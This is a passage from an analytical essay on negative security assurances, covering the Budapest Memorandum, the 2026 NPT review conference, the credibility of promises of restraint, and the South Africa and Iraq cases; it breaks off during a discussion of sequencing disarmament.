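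1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it, and never use any of their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
3. refrain from economic coercion designed to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, involving nuclear weapons;
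5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, subject to the association exception;
6. consult one another if a question arose about these commitments.

Only the fourth of these is a positive assurance, and it depends on a Council where Russia has a veto. The Americans did not want it to be stronger. Steven Pifer, who led their negotiating team, later explained why they chose "assurances" over "guarantees": "we were not prepared to extend a military commitment" (quoted in Alexei Hoffman, *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*). The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

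The legal status of the memorandum is still disputed. It has no expiry date or withdrawal clause, and it took effect on signature, without ratification. The UN has published it in its treaty series, but publication does not make a text binding. In 2013 the American embassy in Minsk said the memorandum was not legally binding, but insisted that the United States took its commitments seriously.

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, breaking at least the first two undertakings. Ukraine asked for consultations. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris in March, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who was in the city, did not join them. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea that month. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had made no promises. Lavrov later ignored the first three undertakings and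 argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum gives no court jurisdiction, so when Ukraine later sued Russia at the ICJ, it had to rely on conventions about terrorist financing, racial discrimination and genocide.

Five days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine would invoke the Budapest Memorandum's consultation clause for the fourth and last time. No consultations took place. The United States and Britain have since sent arms and imposed sanctions, which the memorandum did not oblige them to do.

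### Why it failed

Hoffman thinks the 1994 promise to Ukraine was too weak. The guarantors listed what they would refrain from doing, but nobody had to act if one of them broke its word. He wants the United States to stop offering such assurances and to conclude future disarmament deals only with a commitment equivalent to NATO's Article 5 or a timetable for joining an alliance. Nobody offered Ukraine anything like this in 1994. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom Hoffman cites, had warned a year earlier that no state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, and concluded that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. If the promise was too weak, the realistic alternative was a harder bargain or no bargain, rather than better drafting.

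Others blame Russia's decision to break its word, whatever form its promise took, and there is good evidence for this. The UN Charter, which is binding, already prohibited the invasion. In 1997 Russia also signed a friendship treaty with Ukraine, later ratified by both parliaments, in which each recognised the other's borders. That treaty was in force in 2014 and did not stop Russia from taking Crimea. So a more binding version of the same negative promises would probably have failed too. Hoffman is right that the lack of a duty to respond mattered, but that is a different defect from weak legal form.

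A third view is that Ukraine had no usable deterrent to trade. On this account, it gave up weapons it could not fire or maintain in return for fuel, money, better relations with the West and a written recognition of its borders. That makes the bargain look sensible for 1994, and it limits what a state with a working arsenal can learn from the case. This view does not excuse Russia, and the warheads still had value, since Ukraine might have gained control of some of them and both Washington and Moscow plainly wanted them gone.

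Many Ukrainians now regret the deal. In polls that Hoffman cites, about 30 per cent wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, and 73 per cent wanted to restore them in December 2024. That month, the foreign ministry called the memorandum a monument to short-sightedness and refused any substitute for NATO membership.

### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan, two other Soviet successor states, received the same assurances from the same guarantors on the same day. Belarus, which had 81 mobile missiles, asked for nothing in advance and finished disarming in November 1996. Kazakhstan had about 1,410 warheads, including those on 104 of the heaviest missiles in the Soviet force.

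Belarus let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory in February 2022. A referendum three days later removed the country's nuclear-free status from its constitution, and Russian tactical nuclear weapons arrived in 2023. The defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, justified them by citing the "non-fulfillment" of the guarantees given in Budapest. The Belarusian government regards Western sanctions as economic coercion, which the third undertaking prohibits. The United States denies this, and the memorandum designates no one to settle the dispute. The US embassy was answering such a complaint when it called the memorandum non-binding.

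Nobody has attacked Kazakhstan. But in June 2022, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sitting beside Putin, refused to recognise Russia's two client republics in eastern Ukraine. Within a day, a senior Russian legislator replied that "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine". Kazakhstan has never publicly accused Russia of violating the memorandum. It shares a border of more than 7,600 kilometres with Russia, and about 80 per cent of its oil exports cross Russian territory. In 2025 it gave contracts for nuclear reactors to both Russian and Chinese companies.

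Hoffman counts all three countries as failures of the same model. This seems too strong. Belarus's government moved towards Russia for its own reasons, above all the contested election of 2020 and the sanctions that followed, and no assurance could have prevented that. Kazakhstan's guarantors have left it alone, as a negative assurance promises, though Russia may simply have had no reason to attack. Hoffman may well be right that the memorandum is irrelevant to Kazakhstan's security, but thirty years of peace are poor evidence for that.

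Kazakhstan also has a firmer promise than the Budapest Memorandum, because it belongs to the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose protocol Russia ratified in 2015. That promise covers only nuclear weapons, while Kazakhstan is more likely to worry about a conventional attack like the one on Ukraine. Its government still presents disarmament as an achievement. First Deputy Foreign Minister Yerzhan Ashikbayev warned of eroding arms control and declining trust among the major powers at the 2026 NPT review conference, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026).

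### What Ukraine has sought since

Ukraine has sought promises of action. By November 2025 it had signed 28 bilateral security agreements, after the G7 group of rich democracies issued a declaration in Vilnius in 2023. Most of these agreements offer weapons, training and rapid consultation after a new attack. The British agreement of January 2024 runs for ten years and provides for consultation within 24 hours. Either side can end the American agreement of June 2024 with six months' notice. Hoffman notes that Ukraine and Lithuania state in their agreement that it is not an alternative to NATO membership.

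The peace talks that began in late 2025 produced a stronger offer with more conditions. A leaked American draft of 28 points provided for a "decisive coordinated military response" if Russia invaded again. Ukraine would lose the guarantee if it invaded Russia or fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause". The 20-point version that Zelensky presented in December dropped the reference to the two cities, but the guarantee would still lapse if Ukraine attacked Russia or fired on Russian territory without provocation.

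These are compliance conditions attached to a positive guarantee, and their effect depends on who decides what counts as a cause or a provocation. A guarantor that did not want to fight could treat one disputed missile as enough to end its obligation. Russia would also have a reason to stage an incident, or to provoke a Ukrainian reply and deny the provocation. The Budapest Memorandum had no lapse clause of this kind, but it also contained almost no commitments that could lapse. A fairer text would suspend the guarantee only after an agreed body had established the facts.

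The duration was also in dispute. Zelensky reported in late December that Washington had offered 15 years and that he had asked for as many as 50. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire, and Zelensky said the American text was ready to be signed and would then go to Congress. The *Financial Times* reported that month that Washington was making its guarantee conditional on a peace deal likely to require Ukraine to give up territory in the Donbas. The guarantees were meant to take effect after a ceasefire, and the Lowy Institute essay still counted the war as under way in September, so they had not yet been tested.

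### The dispute over a general treaty

The non-aligned states want an assurance that is legally binding, unconditional and open to every non-nuclear party to the NPT. China supports a binding treaty, as does Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT that has introduced a General Assembly resolution on assurances every year since 1990. The United States, Britain and France prefer declarations that they can revise when their doctrine changes. Besides the old concern about allies, the nuclear powers hesitate, according to NTI, because they fear that a universal treaty would limit their options in an unforeseen crisis.

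Khurshid maintains that these powers would give up little by signing a treaty, since they would not have to move any warheads. But they would lose the freedom to revise the promise, which is what would make a treaty useful to recipients. They evidently value that freedom, or they would have signed long ago. She is more convincing when she argues that a binding promise would survive changes of government better than a policy statement and would make nuclear threats more politically damaging to those who make them. She also hopes that it could reassure South Korea, Japan and Germany, but this is doubtful, at least for South Korea, which mainly fears North Korea, a state that would be unlikely to sign.

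A binding promise can have conditions. In 2003 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that campaigns for disarmament, proposed a draft treaty that would qualify the assurances in certain circumstances. Ireland suggested in 2011 that a treaty should cover states that comply with the NPT. These proposals resemble the zone protocols in which Britain and France already give binding promises with exceptions. China's worldwide promise has no exceptions but takes the form of a declaration. Non-nuclear states that insist on a promise that is both binding and unconditional may be asking for the version least likely to win Western agreement, although a treaty full of exceptions would give them little that the declarations do not.

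The 2026 NPT review conference did not bring a treaty closer. In mid-May, delegations commented on the draft's section on disarmament and negative assurances (Arms Control Association, *Into the Final Week*). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then produced a shorter text. According to the UnitedNations, by the fourth revision he had removed or weakened the first draft's stronger wording on legally binding assurances, among other passages. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, compared the last two versions for InDepthNews (2026) and found that the draft of 21 May had already lost nearly every meaningful commitment on disarmament.

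*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that many non-nuclear states suspected heavy lobbying by the nuclear powers. The American delegate told the closing session that his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision, so Washington could at least tolerate the weaker wording on assurances. The conference failed mainly over a paragraph on Iran. Viet never put the text to a decision, and the next review conference will not meet until 2031.

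Negative security assurances are item 4 on the Conference on Disarmament's 2026 agenda. Members debated them again in June and made no progress. The conference decides by consensus, and governments hold one item back until they get movement on another. The EU, for example, recognises the "legitimate interest" of non-nuclear states in unequivocal assurances but gives priority to a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, a negotiation that Pakistan has blocked for years. Khurshid blames the consensus rule for much of the delay. Pakistan's representative, who held the presidency at the end of the 2026 session, blamed the members. He compared the conference to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). His view has some support, since the same body negotiated major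 treaties under much the same rules. In 2012 no working group on assurances met, even though no member openly opposed one.

### Whether a hedged promise is worth anything

After the Budapest Memorandum, a promise with an exit can seem worthless. On this argument, a hedge always lets the guarantor escape without penalty, so the promise cannot affect what the guarantor does and is therefore of no use to the recipient.

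The opening step is true only of some hedges. A right to withdraw at will covers every situation, but an association exception covers only joint attacks, and the promise still holds outside them. Suppose that a recipient would lose L in an attack, that a share h of the dangerous situations falls under a hedge, and that the promise lowers the probability of attack from p to q in the rest. The promise is then worth (1 − h)(p − q)L, which is zero only if the hedge covers every situation or the promise has no effect where it applies. If the hedge covers 60 per cent of the dangerous situations and the promise lowers the probability from 5 to 4 per cent in the rest, the promise is worth 0.4 per cent of L. That is small, but it may be worth having if L is the destruction of a country.

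The calculation is too favorable to hedged assurances because it treats h as fixed. A guarantor that controls the hedge can enlarge it when it wants to attack, by declaring that it has found a breach of the treaty or an unprovoked missile. The recipient should therefore discount an assurance heavily if the guarantor decides for itself whether the hedge applies, and much less if that depends on an independent finding.

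A guarantor can rarely withdraw without consequences, either. To leave a zone protocol it has to give months of notice, which alarms the recipient and gives other governments time to react. Even withdrawing a declaration would be public, and others would read it as a threat. A guarantor faces less of a reaction when it stretches an exception and denies that anything has changed, so vague exceptions may do more harm than an explicit exit clause with notice. The Budapest Memorandum gives the sceptics limited support. Russia did not need a hedge to break its undertakings in 2014. They had no withdrawal clause, and Russia relied on excuses the text did not contain and accepted the sanctions.

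It is harder to show that the promise changes what the guarantor does. Talmadge and colleagues found distrust of no-first-use pledges, even China's unhedged one, which suggests that enemies expect such pledges to have little effect. If they are right, p and q are nearly equal and removing every hedge adds almost nothing. This objection is more serious than the one about exits, and it applies to firm promises too.

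A promise may still help a recipient without restraining the guarantor. Ukraine received fuel and money as part of its bargain, and friendly governments could cite the Budapest Memorandum as a specific broken commitment when they imposed sanctions. But these benefits come from the wider deal and from other governments, and a country under invasion would value protection more.

So the claim is false as stated, but a weaker version is true. A hedged assurance can be a reasonable exchange for a concession that the recipient can reverse, or for a weapon it could never have used, but it is a poor exchange for a working deterrent that the recipient cannot rebuild before an attack, especially when the guarantor decides for itself whether the hedge applies.

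## Why a stronger party's promise is hard to believe

The wording and legal form of an assurance matter only if the recipient expects the guarantor to keep its word. Recipients often doubt that it will, because giving up a weapon makes it safer for the guarantor to break the promise, and better drafting cannot change that.

### How disarming changes the bargain

Schelling saw that a promise of restraint is harder to make believable when a government wants its opponent to give something up than when it only wants to deter an attack. A government that only wants to deter is already leaving its opponent alone, which is evidence that it will continue to do so, while one that demands a concession has no such evidence. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote his example of a gunman who orders someone to move back a mile. The gunman has to convince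 the other person that he will not shoot if they obey and will not come back to demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was difficult to show in advance without a long record of keeping such promises.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why governments fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that they may be unable to find a settlement that both would later keep. The difficulty is greatest when they are bargaining over a source of power, such as a mountain pass. Czechoslovakia surrendered its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938, which left it less able to resist Germany's next demand. Giving up a weapons programme can weaken a state in a similar way.

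Suppose two governments dispute a territory worth 100. The weaker one can expect to hold on to 40 while it has a weapons programme, but only 15 without it. The stronger government promises to respect the share of 40 if the weaker one disarms, and may mean it. But once the programme is gone, the stronger government can demand another 25, and the weaker one would gain nothing by fighting, since that would leave it with 15 anyway. The weaker government can foresee this, so it keeps the programme, and both sides continue to bear the burden and danger of the dispute.

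Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind many such failures. If the stronger side could hand over 25 in advance and could not take it back, the weaker side could safely disarm. The fuel and money that Ukraine received were partly an advance transfer of this kind. When power shifts quickly and greatly, the stronger side may be unable to hand over enough in advance, and its promises about the future cannot make up the difference.

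The recipient's disarmament also weakens the guarantor's motive to reassure it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, shows that a state has a reason to prove its good intentions only if a distrustful opponent could harm it in response. A recipient with a weapons programme can speed it up. Once it has dismantled the programme, it has much less to threaten with, and the guarantor may no longer care what it believes.

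### The assurance dilemma

The guarantors discussed so far break their word because they gain by doing so. The political scientist Reid Pauly argues that a government might also use air strikes or sanctions after getting what it wanted, even though they hurt the government that uses them. Many theorists have assumed that no government would do this. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes the fear of punishment after compliance as an understudied type of commitment problem, and *The Art of Coercion* (2025) develops the theory at book length.

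Pauly's central idea is the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threat more credible also make its promise to withhold the punishment less credible. If it mobilises troops or recruits allies to show that it is serious, the other side wonders whether it will attack anyway. Sending the troops home reassures the other side but makes the threat look weak.

Chinese intervention in the Korean War may be an example. According to Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and his co-authors cite, the American advance across the 38th parallel in October 1950 convinced Mao Zedong that the United States was bent on aggression, and he dismissed the promises of restraint that followed.

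The dilemma would help to explain why strong states' threats so often fail. The introduction to Pauly's book, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives three estimates of how often American threats have succeeded: 18, 29 and 31 per cent. Stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36 per cent of cases. If power alone made threats effective, these figures should be much higher.

Pauly gives several reasons why a government might punish an opponent that has complied. The government may never have been sincere, as when Japan went on negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. It may also want to make an example of its opponent, as Henry Kissinger did in 1975 when he called for air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of an American ship.

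Even a sincere government can punish a country that has complied, often because it has attached the same penalty to several demands. If a country is under sanctions for both its weapons programme and its human rights record, giving up the programme may not end the sanctions. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own penalty, so that the country gets some relief for each concession.

A government can also lose control of its partners. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British fort in North America and let the garrison leave, but his Native American allies, who had expected plunder, attacked the retreating column. A legislature can undermine a promise in the same way if it has the power to keep sanctions in place. Pauly advises governments to sideline or win over such partners before they offer a deal. Negative security assurances have this problem because they bind only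 the state that gives them. For example, an American promise not to attack a country does not commit Israel to hold back as well.

Finally, a concession can make matters worse by revealing information. A government that admits to a secret laboratory may convince its opponents that it has others. It will be more willing to admit to the laboratory if its opponents can show that they already know about it, because the admission then adds nothing to the case against it.

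Pauly separates the fear of immediate punishment from the longer-term fear that Fearon and Powell describe. He thinks the immediate fear matters more to a government deciding whether to give in, and that relieving it alone can make a bargain possible. This is plausible for sanctions, which a country can watch its opponents lift. It is less helpful for a negative security assurance, which has to hold for as long as the recipient goes without the weapon. A guarantor could follow Pauly's advice, reach a deal, and still be tempted to break it ten years later.

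### When a harsher threat makes refusal more likely

An example with invented figures shows how the dilemma can change a recipient's decision. A government that keeps its weapons programme faces a 30 per cent chance of a military strike, which would cause a loss of 60, so its expected loss is 18. If it complies, it loses the programme, worth 10, and runs a risk r that the guarantor will betray it, which would cause a further loss of 100. Its expected loss is then 10 + 100r, so it should comply only if r is below 8 per cent.

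Suppose that r is 5 per cent. Complying then means a loss of 15, which is less than 18, so the government gives up the programme. The guarantor then tries to secure this result by moving bombers into range and declaring that the regime cannot be trusted. These moves raise the chance of a strike to 50 per cent, but they also raise the chance of betrayal to 25 per cent.

| Situation | Expected loss from keeping the programme | Expected loss from complying | Decision |
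|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | 30% × 60 = 18 | 10 + 5% × 100 = 15 | Comply |
| Harsher threat, same risk of betrayal | 50% × 60 = 30 | 10 + 5% × 100 = 15 | Comply |
| Harsher threat, higher risk of betrayal | 50% × 60 = 30 | 10 + 25% × 100 = 35 | Refuse |

A harsher threat has some of the effect its supporters want, because the government will now accept a risk of betrayal of up to 20 per cent instead of 8. This agrees with Pauly's view that states take bigger gambles to escape worse punishments. But in this example the threat also raises the actual risk to 25 per cent. The extra pressure would have worked if the guarantor had kept that risk below 20 per cent. More pressure therefore does not always backfire under the assurance dilemma, but the guarantor has to consider both effects, and the one on its promise is easy to overlook.

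### South Africa

Pauly tests the theory on four countries, including South Africa and Iraq, where internal records show what the government under pressure was thinking. These cases mostly concern sanctions and conventional force, so they are evidence about assurances in the broad sense that Knopf prefers, not about promises not to use nuclear weapons.

From 1975 the United States and others pressed South Africa's white-minority government to end apartheid, join the NPT and open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that its satellites had found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador warned of "the most serious consequences" for relations, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance offered to show the South Africans photographs. President Jimmy Carter cared mainly about preventing a test. He wrote on a memo that if the South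 Africans had to lie about their plans, his officials should let them save face.

South Africa called off its planned test and promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. Pauly sees this as a partial success for sharing knowledge, since the South Africans could no longer hide the site. But they did not intend to keep the promise, and in private they took the crisis as a reason to continue. On 31 August their embassy in Washington reported that American policy had a momentum that would be hard to stop even if the Carter administration changed its mind. Andre Buys, who later worked on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa completed its first nuclear device by the end of 1979.

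By 1985 sanctions were hurting South Africa. That September a cabinet committee reconsidered the nuclear programme and decided to keep its goal of seven weapons. President Ronald Reagan had tried a softer approach, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto of a law that combined the nuclear and anti-apartheid demands. An American envoy told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform at home. The South Africans were therefore right to think that joining the NPT would not be enough. The United States had good reasons to insist on an end to apartheid, but doing so left it with little to offer in return for giving up the bomb alone.

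This is good evidence that the government expected no reward for nuclear restraint, but weaker evidence that a reward would have changed its mind. South Africa wanted the bomb partly because it was fighting forces in Angola backed by Cuban troops and Soviet weapons. Some of the clearest statements about sanctions also come from the memoirs and later interviews of people who had built the bomb and had an interest in blaming outsiders. The embassy's 1977 report is more convincing because it was written at the time.

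The end of the programme is weaker evidence about assurances. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided to give up both apartheid and the bomb. Cuban forces were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was in decline, and white leaders did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government. Pauly himself accepts that these reasons largely explain the decision. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa's accession to the NPT was completed.

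The South Africans were afraid to admit that they had built nuclear weapons. They dismantled their six bombs in secret and at first told the IAEA's inspectors only that they had produced weapons-grade uranium. Waldo Stumpf, a leading official in the programme, said they had watched the inspectors' confrontation with Iraq and feared similar treatment. The IAEA concentrated on accounting for the uranium and did not press the South Africans to say what it had been for. De Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993, after the inspectors had spent more than a year in the country.

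### Iraq

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. The recordings give an unusually direct view of how a government under threat judged its enemies' promises.

In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor complex near Baghdad without first making a public threat, so Iraq was offered no chance to avoid the attack by backing down. Saddam Hussein had expected Israel to use force. After the attack he put more resources into the nuclear programme and told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies.

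After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and let in UN inspectors. But it destroyed many items secretly and disclosed only what it thought its opponents already knew, because it feared that new revelations would bring more punishment. The inspectors found the gaps and suspected that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Iraq admitted more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 and revealed a great deal about the old programmes.

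By then Iraqi leaders were coming to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". After 1998 they had more reason to think so, because the Clinton administration made clear that it wanted Saddam removed and that sanctions would last as long as he was in power.

Pauly rates how credible threats and assurances looked to Iraq in each period. For 1991 to 1998, he rates the credibility of threats as consistently high, but his ratings for assurances vary. Iraq made concessions in 1991–93 and 1995, when he rates assurances as medium or better, and none in 1994 or 1996–98, when he rates them as low. Credible threats alone cannot explain this pattern. However, the ratings are Pauly's own judgments, and the defection is an obvious alternative explanation for the admissions of 1995.

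The last round is harder to explain this way. Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, although Pauly rates assurances as low that year and the threat as higher than before. The threat may have been severe enough to make complying worth the risk even with weak assurances, or Saddam may have had less to lose from inspections because he had no programme left to give up. The United States invaded a few months later. Robert Jervis, whom Cebul and his co-authors quote, complained that the Bush administration had weakened its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed. A leader who expects to be overthrown whether or not he disarms has no reason to make his country easier to invade.

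### Ways to make a promise more credible

Political scientists call an action a costly signal if a bluffer would lose too much by taking it. Fearon distinguished between tying hands, which means arranging in advance to lose more if one breaks one's word, and sinking costs, which means giving up something immediately and irrecoverably. According to Yoder, Kai Quek added two more types in 2021. Installment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does. Reducible costs fall due immediately, but the sender may recover some of the money or effort, depending on what it does next. A party can also rely on its reputation or on a third party. The table gives an example of each.

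| Method | When the sender pays | In a threat | In a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public ultimatum that voters would punish a leader for dropping | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk costs | At once | Spending on fortifications in a disputed area | Scrapping weapons that would be useful against other enemies |
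| Installment costs | Later, in any event | A long, fixed lease on a forward base | Yearly payments that the sender cannot cancel |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a possible return | Deploying troops who would help to win a war | Building a power station in the recipient's country that earns money only in peacetime |
| Reputation | When others stop believing it | A record of carrying out threats | A record of leaving alone those who complied |
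| Third party | When the third party acts | Allies committed to joining an attack | An outside body that can impose a penalty for betrayal |

Yoder argues that most of these methods suit threats better than promises of restraint. Tying hands is the clearest case. A leader who means to fight loses nothing by making a public threat, because he won't face the backlash for backing down. A public promise of peace binds a leader less, because voters often dislike a leader who looks weak more than one who breaks a promise to an enemy. Voters who were already hostile to the recipient may even approve of the breach. Allies could punish the guarantor, but only if they disapprove of the breach, matter to the guarantor and can find protection elsewhere.

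Negative security assurances are also hard to believe because they are meant to last for decades. Fearon thought a leader could tie his hands fairly well in a crisis lasting days, but not over a long period in which governments and circumstances change. A ratified treaty is probably the best available way to tie a successor's hands, but it can fail, as Russia's treaty with Ukraine shows.

Sunk costs can make a promise of restraint convincing, but they burden honest guarantors as well as bluffers. A nuclear power could reassure a small country by scrapping the weapons it would use against that country, but it would usually also need those weapons against other nuclear powers. Honest guarantors therefore tend to choose signals that require less sacrifice, such as declarations, which a dishonest guarantor can easily imitate. Pauly adds that a guarantor that destroys its means of punishment can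 no longer threaten a recipient that cheats.

Reducible costs usually make threats more credible than promises, because most of them are military investments. Troops near a border show resolve and would be useful in a war, but they don't make a promise not to attack more believable. Commercial investments might work better, since the guarantor would lose them if it attacked, but they can make the recipient dependent. After Hawaii's 1876 trade agreement with the United States, the Hawaiian sugar industry came to rely on American buyers. The United States then used this reliance to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

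Secret promises carry a kind of installment cost that does suit restraint. If a leader makes a private concession to an enemy, the enemy could leak it at any time, and a hawkish public might then punish him. Keren Yarhi-Milo called this tying hands behind closed doors, but Yoder points out that the leader runs the risk whether or not he keeps his word. A secret promise therefore shows that the leader was serious when he made it, but it does much less to bind his successors, who may not know about it.

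Barbara Walter has argued that third parties can help end civil wars by guaranteeing the safety of both sides. Between states, it is hard to find a third party that can restrain the guarantor. In 2023 Qatar agreed to oversee the release of $6 billion of Iranian money as part of a prisoner exchange, but it refroze the money under American pressure after Hamas attacked Israel. A third party that depends on the guarantor is of little use to the recipient when the guarantor breaks its promise. A stronger or more independent one might help, but few exist when the guarantor is a superpower.

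### Experiments on power and reputation

Cebul and his co-authors tested two of these ideas in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint towards states that had complied in the past. Greater power made China's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A record of restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were most willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances.

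This supports the claim that a strong guarantor has a special problem, and it suggests that a good record helps. The effect was modest: in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025), a bad reputation lowered the credibility of Chinese assurances by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. As far as the experiment could tell, reputation mattered about as much for a strong China as for a weak one. So a strong guarantor can make its assurances more credible by behaving well, but it does not seem to get any extra benefit that would offset its disadvantage.

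Makito Takei ran a harder test in May 2024 with 1,515 American adults. Each read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and half also read that this departed from an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. They all then rated how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. Takei expected reputation to matter less than in the earlier experiment because Americans were only observers of the dispute and there was no crisis or specific demand.

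Information about the broken commitment still mattered, and clearly more for China than for Japan. It lowered China's score by 0.40 points and reduced the share of respondents who were likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and its share of believers fell by 5 points, a change that just missed statistical significance. The groups averaged about 379 people, slightly fewer than the 392 that Takei's calculation called for, so the lack of significance is not good evidence that the information had no effect for Japan.

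Takei concludes that breaking a promise of peace damages a rival's credibility more than an ally's. This is worrying for a state that relies on such a promise, because the governments best able to punish a guarantor are often its friends, and they may be the most willing to excuse it. Respondents also still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with a country they had stopped believing on other matters. However, the experiment measured belief among ordinary Americans, not the behavior of governments, and the breach it described was a military build-up, which is much milder than an attack on a state that has disarmed.

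The evidence about voters at home is mixed. In 2015 Jack Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and Quek reported a similar result in 2017. Takei and Philip Paolino could not reproduce the effect in 2023. Yoder treats this as evidence against both earlier studies, while Takei describes it as a replication of only the 2015 study.

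Voters may not make threats much more credible either. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, an experiment with 1,203 US citizens, found that public threats were only slightly more convincing than private ones. The gap between threats and promises of restraint may therefore be smaller than Yoder suggests, at least where domestic politics is concerned. His point about cost is stronger because it does not depend on how voters react.

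### Country studies and alliance statistics

Experiments can isolate a single cause, but their participants don't have to give up weapons. Knopf's edited book, *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012), uses historical evidence instead. It sets out propositions about when assurances work and examines them in seven country cases. The political scientist James Lebovic objected to how those cases were chosen.

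Selection is a serious problem in this field. A study of countries that received special assurances will mostly contain countries that had alarmed someone, and will leave out those that felt safe enough never to consider a bomb, even if general assurances helped them feel safe. Pauly identifies a bias in the other direction. A guarantor that nobody believes will not get a deal, so it never has the chance to break one. Broken promises should therefore be rare in the historical record even if many guarantors are untrustworthy. Pauly still counts Libya, Iran, Ukraine and, by some accounts, Iraq as victims of broken assurances.

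His own figures need similar care. Of 21 attempts to stop a nuclear programme by economic or military threats, he counts 15 (71 per cent) as successful. That is about twice the rate for threats in general, and he attributes it partly to governments' inventive ways of giving assurances. But he counts any real concession as a success, even a temporary one. Two of the 15 are South Africa's pledges of 1977, which it never meant to keep, and its disarmament after 1989, which he explains mainly by other causes. If these two were not counted as successes, the rate would be 62 per cent. The list also includes West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for protection and had less reason to fear an American attack.

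Statistical studies of alliances have larger samples, but their findings may not apply to negative assurances, because an ally fears a third country, while the recipient of a negative assurance often fears the guarantor itself. The guarantor's military power makes a promise of protection more valuable but a promise of restraint harder to believe. A finding that American allies are less likely to seek nuclear weapons would therefore not show that Iran or North Korea should trust an American promise not to attack.

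Assurances also vary less than alliances, which gives researchers less to study. Some countries have a nuclear-armed ally and others do not, and alliances begin and end at different times, so researchers can make comparisons. The declarations of 1978 and 1995 covered most non-nuclear states at once, and the states left out, such as those outside the NPT, differed from the rest in many other ways that could affect their interest in a bomb. Special assurances vary more, but guarantors offer them mainly to states they already worry about, so a simple comparison could make the promises look useless or even harmful.

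Pauly avoids part of this difficulty by following the same government over time and asking what changed just before it gave in. This requires records of the government's private deliberations. South Africa's became available after apartheid ended and Iraq's after an invasion, so the best evidence about whether governments believe such promises tends to come from governments that have since been replaced.

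## Whether disarmament or the assurance comes first

A government that only partly trusts a guarantor can limit its risk by waiting for the guarantor to act first. Guarantors think the same way about recipients, so negotiators spend much of their time on sequencing, the order in which the recipient's restraint and the guarantor's assurance take effect.

Disarmament and the assurance can be ordered in four ways. The recipient can disarm first and receive the assurance once inspectors are satisfied. The guarantor can give the assurance first and wait for the recipient to disarm. Both can act at the same moment. Or they can alternate in small steps, each continuing only if the other has completed its latest step.

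The order matters because the two sides can't undo their concessions equally fast. A state that has dismantled an enrichment plant and dispersed its engineers needs years to rebuild, while a president can withdraw a promise in a day. A recipient that discovers a betrayal is therefore exposed for years, whereas a guarantor that discovers cheating still has all its weapons and can renew its threats at once. A simultaneous exchange is also uneven, because the recipient finishes its part on the day of the swap while the guarantor has to keep its promise for decades.

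### How small steps work, and when they fail

Small steps help because neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. Suppose a guarantor would gain 100 by breaking its promise after the recipient disarms completely, and 42 by keeping it. In a single exchange, the guarantor would cheat, and a recipient that knows this would refuse the deal.

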